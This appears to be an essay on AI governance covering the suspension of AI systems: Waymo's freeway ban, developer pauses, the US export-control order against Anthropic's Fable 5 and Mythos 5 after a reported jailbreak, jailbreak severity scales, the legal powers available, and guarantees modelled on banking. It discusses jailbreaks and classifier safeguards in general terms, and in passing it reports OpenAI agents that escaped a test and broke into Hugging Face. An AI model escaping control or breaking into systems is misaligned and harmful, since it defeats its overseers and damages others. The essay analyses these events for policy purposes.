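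Martin had good evidence about his own supplier, but he may also have been somewhat lucky. Connaught later had trouble inactivating the virus consistently too, according to the University of Toronto's *From Salk to Sabin*. The same history describes efforts to make the vaccine in Denmark, France, South Africa, West Germany, Britain and Sweden, most of which ended and were said to have ended because of the Cutter incident. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* reports that Americans began to ask how they could know any other vaccine was safe. Similarly, Michigan's decision to close its banks in 1933 had alarmed depositors in other states.

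### Banning one type of use

On 5 November 2026 three driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, drove into a section of Route 101 in California that was closed for construction. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that on 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. The ban applied only to Waymo, whose cars could still carry passengers on city streets.

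The ban covered every Waymo car, not just the four involved. Shared software would explain why three cars made the same mistake at the same closure. The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. That makes sense, since a fault in the shared software would affect cars in those cities too.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zone. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company also claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But a system with a good average record can still be dangerous in one situation, and people were working in those construction zones. The DMV banned only freeway driving, which removed that danger and kept most of the benefit of a service that may well be safer than human drivers. It had gone much further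 with another company, Cruise, in October 2023, when it suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023).

Banning a system from one use works only if the fault affects only that use. City streets also have construction zones and police cars, though traffic there is slower. Waymo's cars have had other problems on ordinary roads, including driving into flooded streets and passing stopped school buses, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

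Waymo had already tried such a suspension. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July. The pause gave engineers time to change the software, but apparently not enough evidence that the change worked. This time, the DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the cars return.

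Developers of general-purpose AI find it harder to separate uses. A car's software can detect whether it is on a freeway, but a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the program's owner. Developers can more easily restrict what a system has access to. The hospital's system could go on drafting letters and booking operating theatres while every copy of the model at every company loses the ability to use passwords.

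### Pausing alone or together

In the cases so far, the suspended systems mostly belonged to one company, or an authority could stop them all. But when the suspected fault lies in methods that every frontier developer uses, a developer may have to decide whether to stop while its competitors continue.

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, Anthropic warns that the world could end up less safe if one developer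 pauses while others continue without strong protections, a passage quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

In the decision model, suppose that customers of a suspended system switch to a competitor's, which has a probability *r* of being unsound and would do the same harm if it were. The suspension then prevents only (*q* − *r*)*H* of expected harm per system, instead of *qH*. If *q* is 10% and *r* is 8%, four-fifths of the safety gain disappears, and if *r* is higher than *q*, the suspension increases the expected harm. The argument depends on whether competitors really are less careful, which any developer can claim and has a commercial reason to believe.

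A pause in training does not immediately send customers elsewhere, but it may let competitors get ahead. How much that matters depends on the length of the pause. OpenAI's framework still committed it to pausing if a model reached a critical level of hacking ability. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it slowed the model's development. After the two-week pause ended, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, while smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued, as Fortune reported. OpenAI used the time to build stronger isolation and monitoring, and later released Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its training that year, even though it had dropped its promise to pause. Both cases suggest that a company can manage a short, partial pause on its own, but they provide little evidence about a long one.

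Developers might accept a longer pause if their competitors paused too. Suppose two developers each score 0 if both carry on. If both pause, each scores 3 because it gains time to fix its models. A developer that pauses alone scores −2. If a developer that carries on alone scores 1, each will pause as long as it can check that the other has. If carrying on alone scores 4, each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so an agreement will need penalties as well as inspections. These scores are invented, and real developers may disagree about which case they are in.

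In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea. The signatories did not ask for a pause now, a distinction Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argues that people who doubt that a slowdown is needed can still support being able to arrange one.

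Critics argue that pauses backfire, partly because safety researchers learn by testing and correcting the newest models, and a pause would leave them studying old ones. This objection is serious for a long pause in all training, but weaker for a suspension of use or a partial pause like OpenAI's, in which smaller experiments continue. The replays of Mythos 5's attack also showed that researchers still had plenty to learn about existing models in 2026.

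Another objection is that chips keep improving during a pause, so developers leap ahead when it ends. The size of the leap depends on the pause's length. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows about 1% in two weeks, 7% in three months and sixteenfold in ten years. Developers could also enlarge the leap by stockpiling chips during the pause. Lifting the restrictions in stages would spread it out, though governments under pressure might not manage that.

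Critics also expect a pause to push research to less careful companies and countries. This is an argument for pausing jointly, but to enforce a joint pause for decades, governments might need to watch computing so closely that the surveillance itself became a threat. Monitoring a few large developers for several months would require much less surveillance.

Finally, a temporary pause may never end. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. But scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on some genetic engineering experiments, and American officials cleared the first of the polio vaccines six days after suspending them all. Those officials asked how each plant inactivated the virus, which inspectors could determine. A pause on advanced AI models may well last indefinitely if it can end only when someone proves a model safe, because nobody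 can do that.

The signatories of the July statement disagree about much of this. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberately pacing AI development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed anyway because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis.

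## Ordering a suspension by law

A developer can pause its own models, but a government needs legal authority to stop them. In June 2026 the US government for the first time used export-control law, which normally governs sensitive goods and technology leaving the country, to cut off access to an AI model.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

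Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

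The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. If the hospital in the hypothetical case had been using Fable 5, it would have lost access to the model that evening, although nobody suspected the hospital of anything.

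Two weeks of intensive talks followed. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, listed in an annex to his letter. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) pointed out that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

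The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That makes sense if officials cared most about who used the model, since they could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

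### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government feared that hostile users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS. The feared abilities included finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown, which relied on press reports.

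Semafor reported that officials also worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China. This may explain why the order was aimed at foreigners. It would have been an odd response to the jailbreak alone, since an American can use a jailbreak just as well.

Anthropic replied the same evening that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Over the next two weeks the company tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce that too, including the much less capable Haiku 4.5.

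If Anthropic was right, the suspension prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Raffi Krikorian, cites more than 80 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, who made this argument and added that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, whose Firefox team had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model. He points out that in a UK government test of a multi-step cyberattack, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and the earlier Mythos model in three. Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally capable, but Mythos was clearly not the only model that could carry out the attack.

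Anthropic's reply doesn't rule out that someone else might have obtained more with the same jailbreak, because Anthropic tested other models on what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. But officials had some reason to doubt the safeguards. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that before the launch the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had also said that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

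The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic cooperated. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says the company refused to fix the problem. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Sacks's account and Anthropic's could both be true, though Krikorian thinks they cannot. A company that considered a flaw trivial might well have declined to fix it immediately.

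### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Working with the government, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

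The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not say how many more, but the number can be large when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests will be harmless. Anthropic had already accepted an unusually high number of false alarms when it launched Fable 5, and many users had complained.

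The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for an emergency order was weak. But CAISI may have reached that view only after two weeks of work that nobody had done by 12 June.

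Anthropic also committed to giving government testers early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It agreed to tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) quotes Lutnick describing the agreement more broadly. He said that Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models as well as these two.

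Only the classifier and the testing addressed the reported jailbreak directly. Most of the other commitments may be sensible, but the government obtained them while keeping Anthropic's best products off the market.

### Grading a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up four scores to find the level.

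| What assessors score | What raises the score | The Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have | None, according to Anthropic; potentially large, according to the government |
| Breadth | It works for many targets and kinds of attack | Narrow, according to Anthropic |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes little effort or skill | Not clear from the public record |
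| Discoverability | It is public or easy to find | Amazon reported it privately, but CNAS says several other companies had also jailbroken the model |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0. On Anthropic's evidence, that is the right grade for the Fable 5 jailbreak, because weaker public models could do the same things. If the jailbreak did unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, the capability score would be high and the other three scores would matter. Officials and the company could have settled much of their disagreement by giving the same tasks to several public models and comparing the results. The government could have done this before the order, as Anthropic did afterward.

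Anthropic had an interest in how the scale turned out. It drafted the scale just after the dispute, and its own case gets the lowest possible grade. As one safeguard, assessors may raise a grade above the calculated level but may not lower it.

More fundamentally, measuring capability gain against existing tools can miss growth in the total help available to attackers. Anthropic illustrates the method with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is reasonable for a single jailbreak. But as public models improve, each new jailbreak may add little to what attackers can already do, even while the total keeps growing. A government worried about that total would need another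 measure.

CNAS proposed its own four criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended. Three resemble Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, which CNAS calls depth, is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long conversations and extended work by agents. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and assess the risk. An advantage of this is that developers wouldn't assess their own models. Officials could then choose a proportionate response, from a simple repair or identity checks up to cutting off public access.

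Both proposals cover only jailbreaks, so they would not have helped anyone judge the break-in at Hugging Face, where no user had tried to corrupt OpenAI's agents.

### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters usually concern particular customers, but this one covered every foreigner.

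Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the case easily. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department control remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, so it is a weak basis for cutting off users elsewhere,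 such as a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services.

No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A short suspension can easily end before a judge examines it, and the next company is then just as unsure of its rights.

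### How officials decided, and how people reacted

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary applications for export licences. Officials therefore needed fewer approvals to suspend a model with hundreds of millions of users than they might need to license the export of a single machine.

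Kessler would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He told the committee that the government had evaluated the risk itself and that CAISI makes such assessments. Krikorian writes that the administration had told its testing unit to stop publishing while the order was being carried out.

The government's defenders cited the danger and the speed of the response. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt lifts curbs on Anthropic's most advanced AI models*. A Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that the department had begun restoring access within two weeks. Officials had good reason to keep the jailbreak secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers. But that does not justify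 withholding written evidence from Anthropic or keeping secret how much danger warrants stopping a model.

Lawmakers from both parties were uneasy about the process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Some allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems also lost access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country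 dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight".

Some people suspected retaliation, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. But on 26 June OpenAI also limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Still, the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it sent Anthropic an order three days after its own. Even if the government had treated the two companies fairly, it could not show this without publishing its reasons.

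### Whether this amounts to licensing

On 2 June, ten days before the order, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It also stated that the relevant section did not authorise mandatory licensing.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that a licensing system emerged anyway. After the order against Anthropic, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch on 8 July. Later that month, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The government reportedly completed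 its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it.

No statute makes an AI developer wait for permission to release a model, so a White House official was formally correct to tell CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's process. If a company that declines to take part can expect to lose its product, the framework is hardly voluntary, and "de facto licensing" seems a fair description, though developers can still choose to take the risk.

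Critics who use this description want different things. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime" and regrets that companies can no longer test their models and then release them freely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that this is the "worst version" of licensing, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to define the power and courts to review its use. Anthropic, too, had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

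Another article in Just Security predicted that the courts would quickly stop any permit system without a plausible basis in law. That may be right for a formal system, but an informal one is harder to challenge. A company that agrees to a request has nothing to appeal, and one that receives an order may have its product back in service before the first hearing.

### What the European Union can order

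The European Union has a statute for this purpose. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. Surprisingly, the Act does not apply this stricter test to withdrawal or recall, which are harsher measures.

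The provider has procedural rights that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and tell the provider how to challenge the decision. Before deciding, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act immediately, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, which is most of the time the whole American dispute took, so the urgent procedure would matter a great deal in practice. The Act sets no date on which a restriction must end.

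Providers' obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. Providers of models on the market before the obligations began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Bills before the US Congress

Several bills would give American officials clearer powers or make developers report dangerous incidents. None had become law by late November 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

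| Bill | What it would do | Reporting deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | 15 days | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | 72 hours | Sent to House committees on 23 July; a sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
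| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department | Seven days | Sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Make developers install a shutdown switch, which the company would control | None reported | A senator blocked a fast-track vote on 16 September |

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to a replacement for the June letter. Its sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, that the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law". Before issuing an order, Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a developer that received an order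 to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check that the developer had complied and report to Congress on the incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

The bill might not have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, and Amazon's researchers may also have been testing Fable 5 when they found the jailbreak.

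It also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A cheaper model could be just as dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine but does not measure risk, because later training can change what a model can do at little cost. The revenue test also leaves out newly released models, which have had no time to earn anything.

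Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report, given that OpenAI's agents escaped and finished breaking into Hugging Face in less than a week. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, would suit such cases better, and the act would require some reports even when no harm has occurred. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. Reports alone cannot stop a model, but they could give officials evidence before they have to decide whether to suspend it.

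Senator Rand Paul, who blocked the AI Emergency Button Act, objected that a broad rule could reach systems throughout the economy. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. A hospital would probably want such a switch if it also had a fallback. Paul's concern is stronger for a switch controlled from Washington, because officials there would not know which patients depended on the system at the time.

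### What a fair order would state

The letter of 12 June could have been much better, with little delay, if it had set out the evidence: what the jailbreak had produced, who had reproduced it, and how other public models did on the same tasks. Anthropic needed the full technique to fix the vulnerability, but a version without the dangerous details would have been enough for the public. In a real emergency, officials may have to act before they finish these tests. If so, they should say that the tests are unfinished and make the order short-term.

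The order should name the models, uses and users it covers, and officials should ask the developer which of these it can restrict separately. Officials would have learned from a brief conversation that a ban on foreigners would switch off the models for everyone. They could instead have suspended only Fable 5's help with cybersecurity and had those requests sent to Opus 4.8, so that other customers could carry on. The jailbreak might also have got past this narrower restriction, but officials could have asked CAISI to check.

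If the suspension had an end date, the government would have to justify continuing it. For example, an emergency order might last 72 hours, and officials could extend it to two weeks only after another department had reviewed the evidence. Any later extension would need new findings, or at least an explanation of what investigators still hoped to learn.

The developer and its customers should be able to appeal the order to a judge or an independent panel that decides within days. The model could stay off in the meantime if the possible harm is serious enough. The judge or panel should rule even if the government lifts the order first, so that the next company knows what the law allows.

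Finally, the order should describe the test that would end the suspension. For Fable 5, the test might have required that CAISI succeed no more than ten times in 1,000 attempts at the reported technique, and obtain nothing beyond what other public models could do. Developers could pass a test like that, but no current model could pass one that required resisting every jailbreak. Commitments about future models should be negotiated separately, because they have no bearing on whether the suspended model is ready to return.

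## Capping losses with guarantees, insurance and operating limits

A model that passes the test set out in a good suspension order may still have faults that nobody tested for, so whoever runs it again risks a loss. They can ask someone else to promise to pay for that loss, or restrict the system so that it cannot do much damage. Economists have studied such promises most closely in banking.

### How a guarantee can stand in for inspection

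Suppose a depositor has £100 in a bank, and there is a 10% chance that the bank is unsound and will pay back only £60. The expected loss is 10% of £40, or £4. If moving the money somewhere safe costs £1 in time and lost interest, the depositor should move it. Finding out whether the bank is sound would cost far more than £4, because it would take someone weeks to go through its loans.

Now suppose a third party promises to make up any shortfall. If it is certain to pay, the expected loss falls to zero and the depositor can stay without knowing how likely the bank is to be unsound, although that likelihood hasn't changed. The depositor does need to know how likely the guarantor is to pay. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss is 10% × 20% × £40, or 80p, and staying still makes sense. If it is only 70%, the expected loss is £1.20 and the depositor should leave.

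The guarantor now bears each depositor's expected loss of £4. If it covers 1,000 such depositors at one bank, its expected loss is £4,000, although it will actually pay either nothing or £40,000. It therefore has a good reason to inspect the bank, and one inspection is enough for all 1,000 depositors. The guarantee moves the job of inspecting the bank from depositors, who could not do it, to a guarantor that may be able to.

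### Why a guarantor may never have to pay

A guarantee can also prevent a loss, as *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed with a mathematical model. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) explained the model with simple numbers. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank puts the money into projects that return $2 per dollar after, say, two years, but only the original dollar if the bank stops them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

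The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 withdraw early, it stops $32 worth of projects to pay them. The other $68 grows to $136, so the remaining 75 depositors get $1.81 each. If more people withdraw early, less is left for those who wait.

| Depositors who withdraw early | What each of the others gets by waiting |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
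| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

A depositor who does not need the money yet should wait if they expect fewer than 57 people to withdraw, and should otherwise withdraw too. Either expectation comes true if everybody holds it. Diamond notes that a newspaper story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they would expect other people to act on it.

If somebody credibly guarantees every deposit, the 75 patient depositors have no reason to withdraw. Only the other 25 withdraw, the bank pays everyone in full, and the guarantor pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig thought governments were the natural guarantors because they can raise taxes, whereas a private insurer has to hold reserves. Their paper was influential, and according to a critical essay published by the Cato Institute, the number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades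 after it appeared.

The guarantee is free only if the bank's projects are certain to pay off when left alone. Diamond and Dybvig assume this to isolate the effect of panic. They contrast their model with the view that depositors run because the bank's assets are no longer worth what it owes. A guarantee can stop that kind of run too, but the guarantor has to cover the shortfall.

An AI system is more like the second kind of bank, because a fault in its weights remains whatever its customers do. Anyone who guarantees an AI system should therefore charge for the expected loss rather than rely on confidence alone to prevent payouts.

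### What makes a guarantee credible

A guarantor must be able to pay when the claims arrive. Suppose the developer of the hospital's system promises 1,000 hospitals to cover each one's losses above £1 million. If a fault in the weights costs every hospital £5 million, the developer owes £4 billion, probably in the same week that its customers stop paying for the model. A separate insurer or a government can offer a more valuable promise because its income does not depend on the model.

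The guarantor also has to be unable to back out. Diamond points out that a deposit insurance law commits a government in advance, while a central bank can decide during a crisis not to lend. The Federal Reserve lent too little in the early 1930s, before the implicit guarantee of 1933. A hospital would similarly want a signed contract, since a reassuring statement from the developer's chief executive may not be binding.

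People must be able to tell what the guarantee covers. If it covers "malfunctions", lawyers could argue for years about whether a system that used a password it came across had malfunctioned. The guarantee must also pay quickly. A hospital that needs temporary staff this week gets little help from a payment in three years, and a depositor who expects a long wait may withdraw their money anyway.

### Ireland's guarantee of 2008

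On 29 September 2008, two weeks after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Irish officials realised that Anglo Irish Bank could not make its payments the next day. The other main banks seemed likely to last only a few weeks. Overnight, the government decided to guarantee some €440 billion that the banks owed, about three times Ireland's annual national income at the bottom of the slump that followed, according to Patrick Honohan's *Distinctive Features of the Irish Banking Crisis* (2023). Honohan became governor of Ireland's central bank a year after the decision.

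The guarantee looked credible because the government had the highest possible credit rating and little debt, it put the promise into law, and the coverage was very broad. The banks' funding recovered until the end of the year. But the government had acted on the central bank's mistaken advice that the banks had enough capital. Supervisors had taken the banks' accounts at face value. The most severe test they had run, in 2006, used a 21% fall in house prices, but prices in Dublin eventually fell by more than 61% after inflation. A state agency paid only €32 billion for property loans on which borrowers owed €74 billion.

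The government had to fill the gap, and investors began to doubt that it could. In September 2010 it started to lose access to borrowing, and the guarantee lost much of its force because people now doubted the government as well as the banks. That November, households and other ordinary customers withdrew €900 million in a single day. Ireland then took emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund. Confidence in the banks' capital began to recover only in March 2011, when the guarantee was two and a half years old and outside consultants had examined the banks' lending loan by loan.

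The Irish state put €66.8 billion into the banks. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* estimates that the net cost had reached €45.7 billion by the end of 2021, including interest. Honohan gives a direct net cost of about €37 billion. The state collected €4.5 billion in fees from the banks for its guarantees and paid about €1.1 billion in claims, so on those figures alone the guarantees made a profit. But there were few claims because the state had put capital into the banks to keep them from defaulting. A guarantor's total costs can therefore be much larger than the claims it pays.

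Most of these losses came from bad loans the banks had made before the guarantee. In *Major banking decisions in Ireland during the financial crisis*, Honohan (2015) told a parliamentary inquiry that the best alternative might have saved €2 billion to €10 billion, and that well over 90% of the cost to the economy was already unavoidable when the guarantee was given. He would have used emergency central bank loans to buy time, nationalised the two weakest banks, and left some existing bondholders out of the guarantee. Leaving out long-term bondholders makes sense if the aim is to stop a run, since they could not demand their money back before their bonds fell due.

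Officials who guaranteed an AI system because its developer's own tests had good results would be relying on much the same kind of evidence as the Irish government did. A generous guarantee could not prevent the losses, just as Ireland's could not.

### Moral hazard and its remedies

Irish bankers took their worst risks before anyone had guaranteed their debts. The usual worry about guarantees is that people will take more risk afterwards because someone else bears the loss, a tendency called *moral hazard*.

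Suppose a developer can earn an extra £2 million by rushing a release, but this adds £5 million to the expected harm. A developer that has to pay for the harm will not rush. If a guarantor covers all the harm for a fixed fee, the developer will gain £2 million by rushing, and the guarantor's expected losses will rise by £5 million. The guarantor has several ways to prevent this.

It can make the developer keep part of the loss. If the developer pays 30% of any harm, rushing costs it £1.5 million and is still profitable. At 50%, rushing costs it £2.5 million and is no longer profitable. In this example, the share has to be above 40% to make rushing unprofitable. But a small company may be unable to pay a large share, and once a loss would bankrupt the company, making the loss larger does not add to the deterrent.

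The guarantor can also charge by risk. If it adds £5 million to the premium of a developer that rushes, the developer has the right incentive and the guarantor breaks even. This requires the guarantor to know who is rushing. Otherwise it has to charge everyone the same, and careful developers pay for the careless ones.

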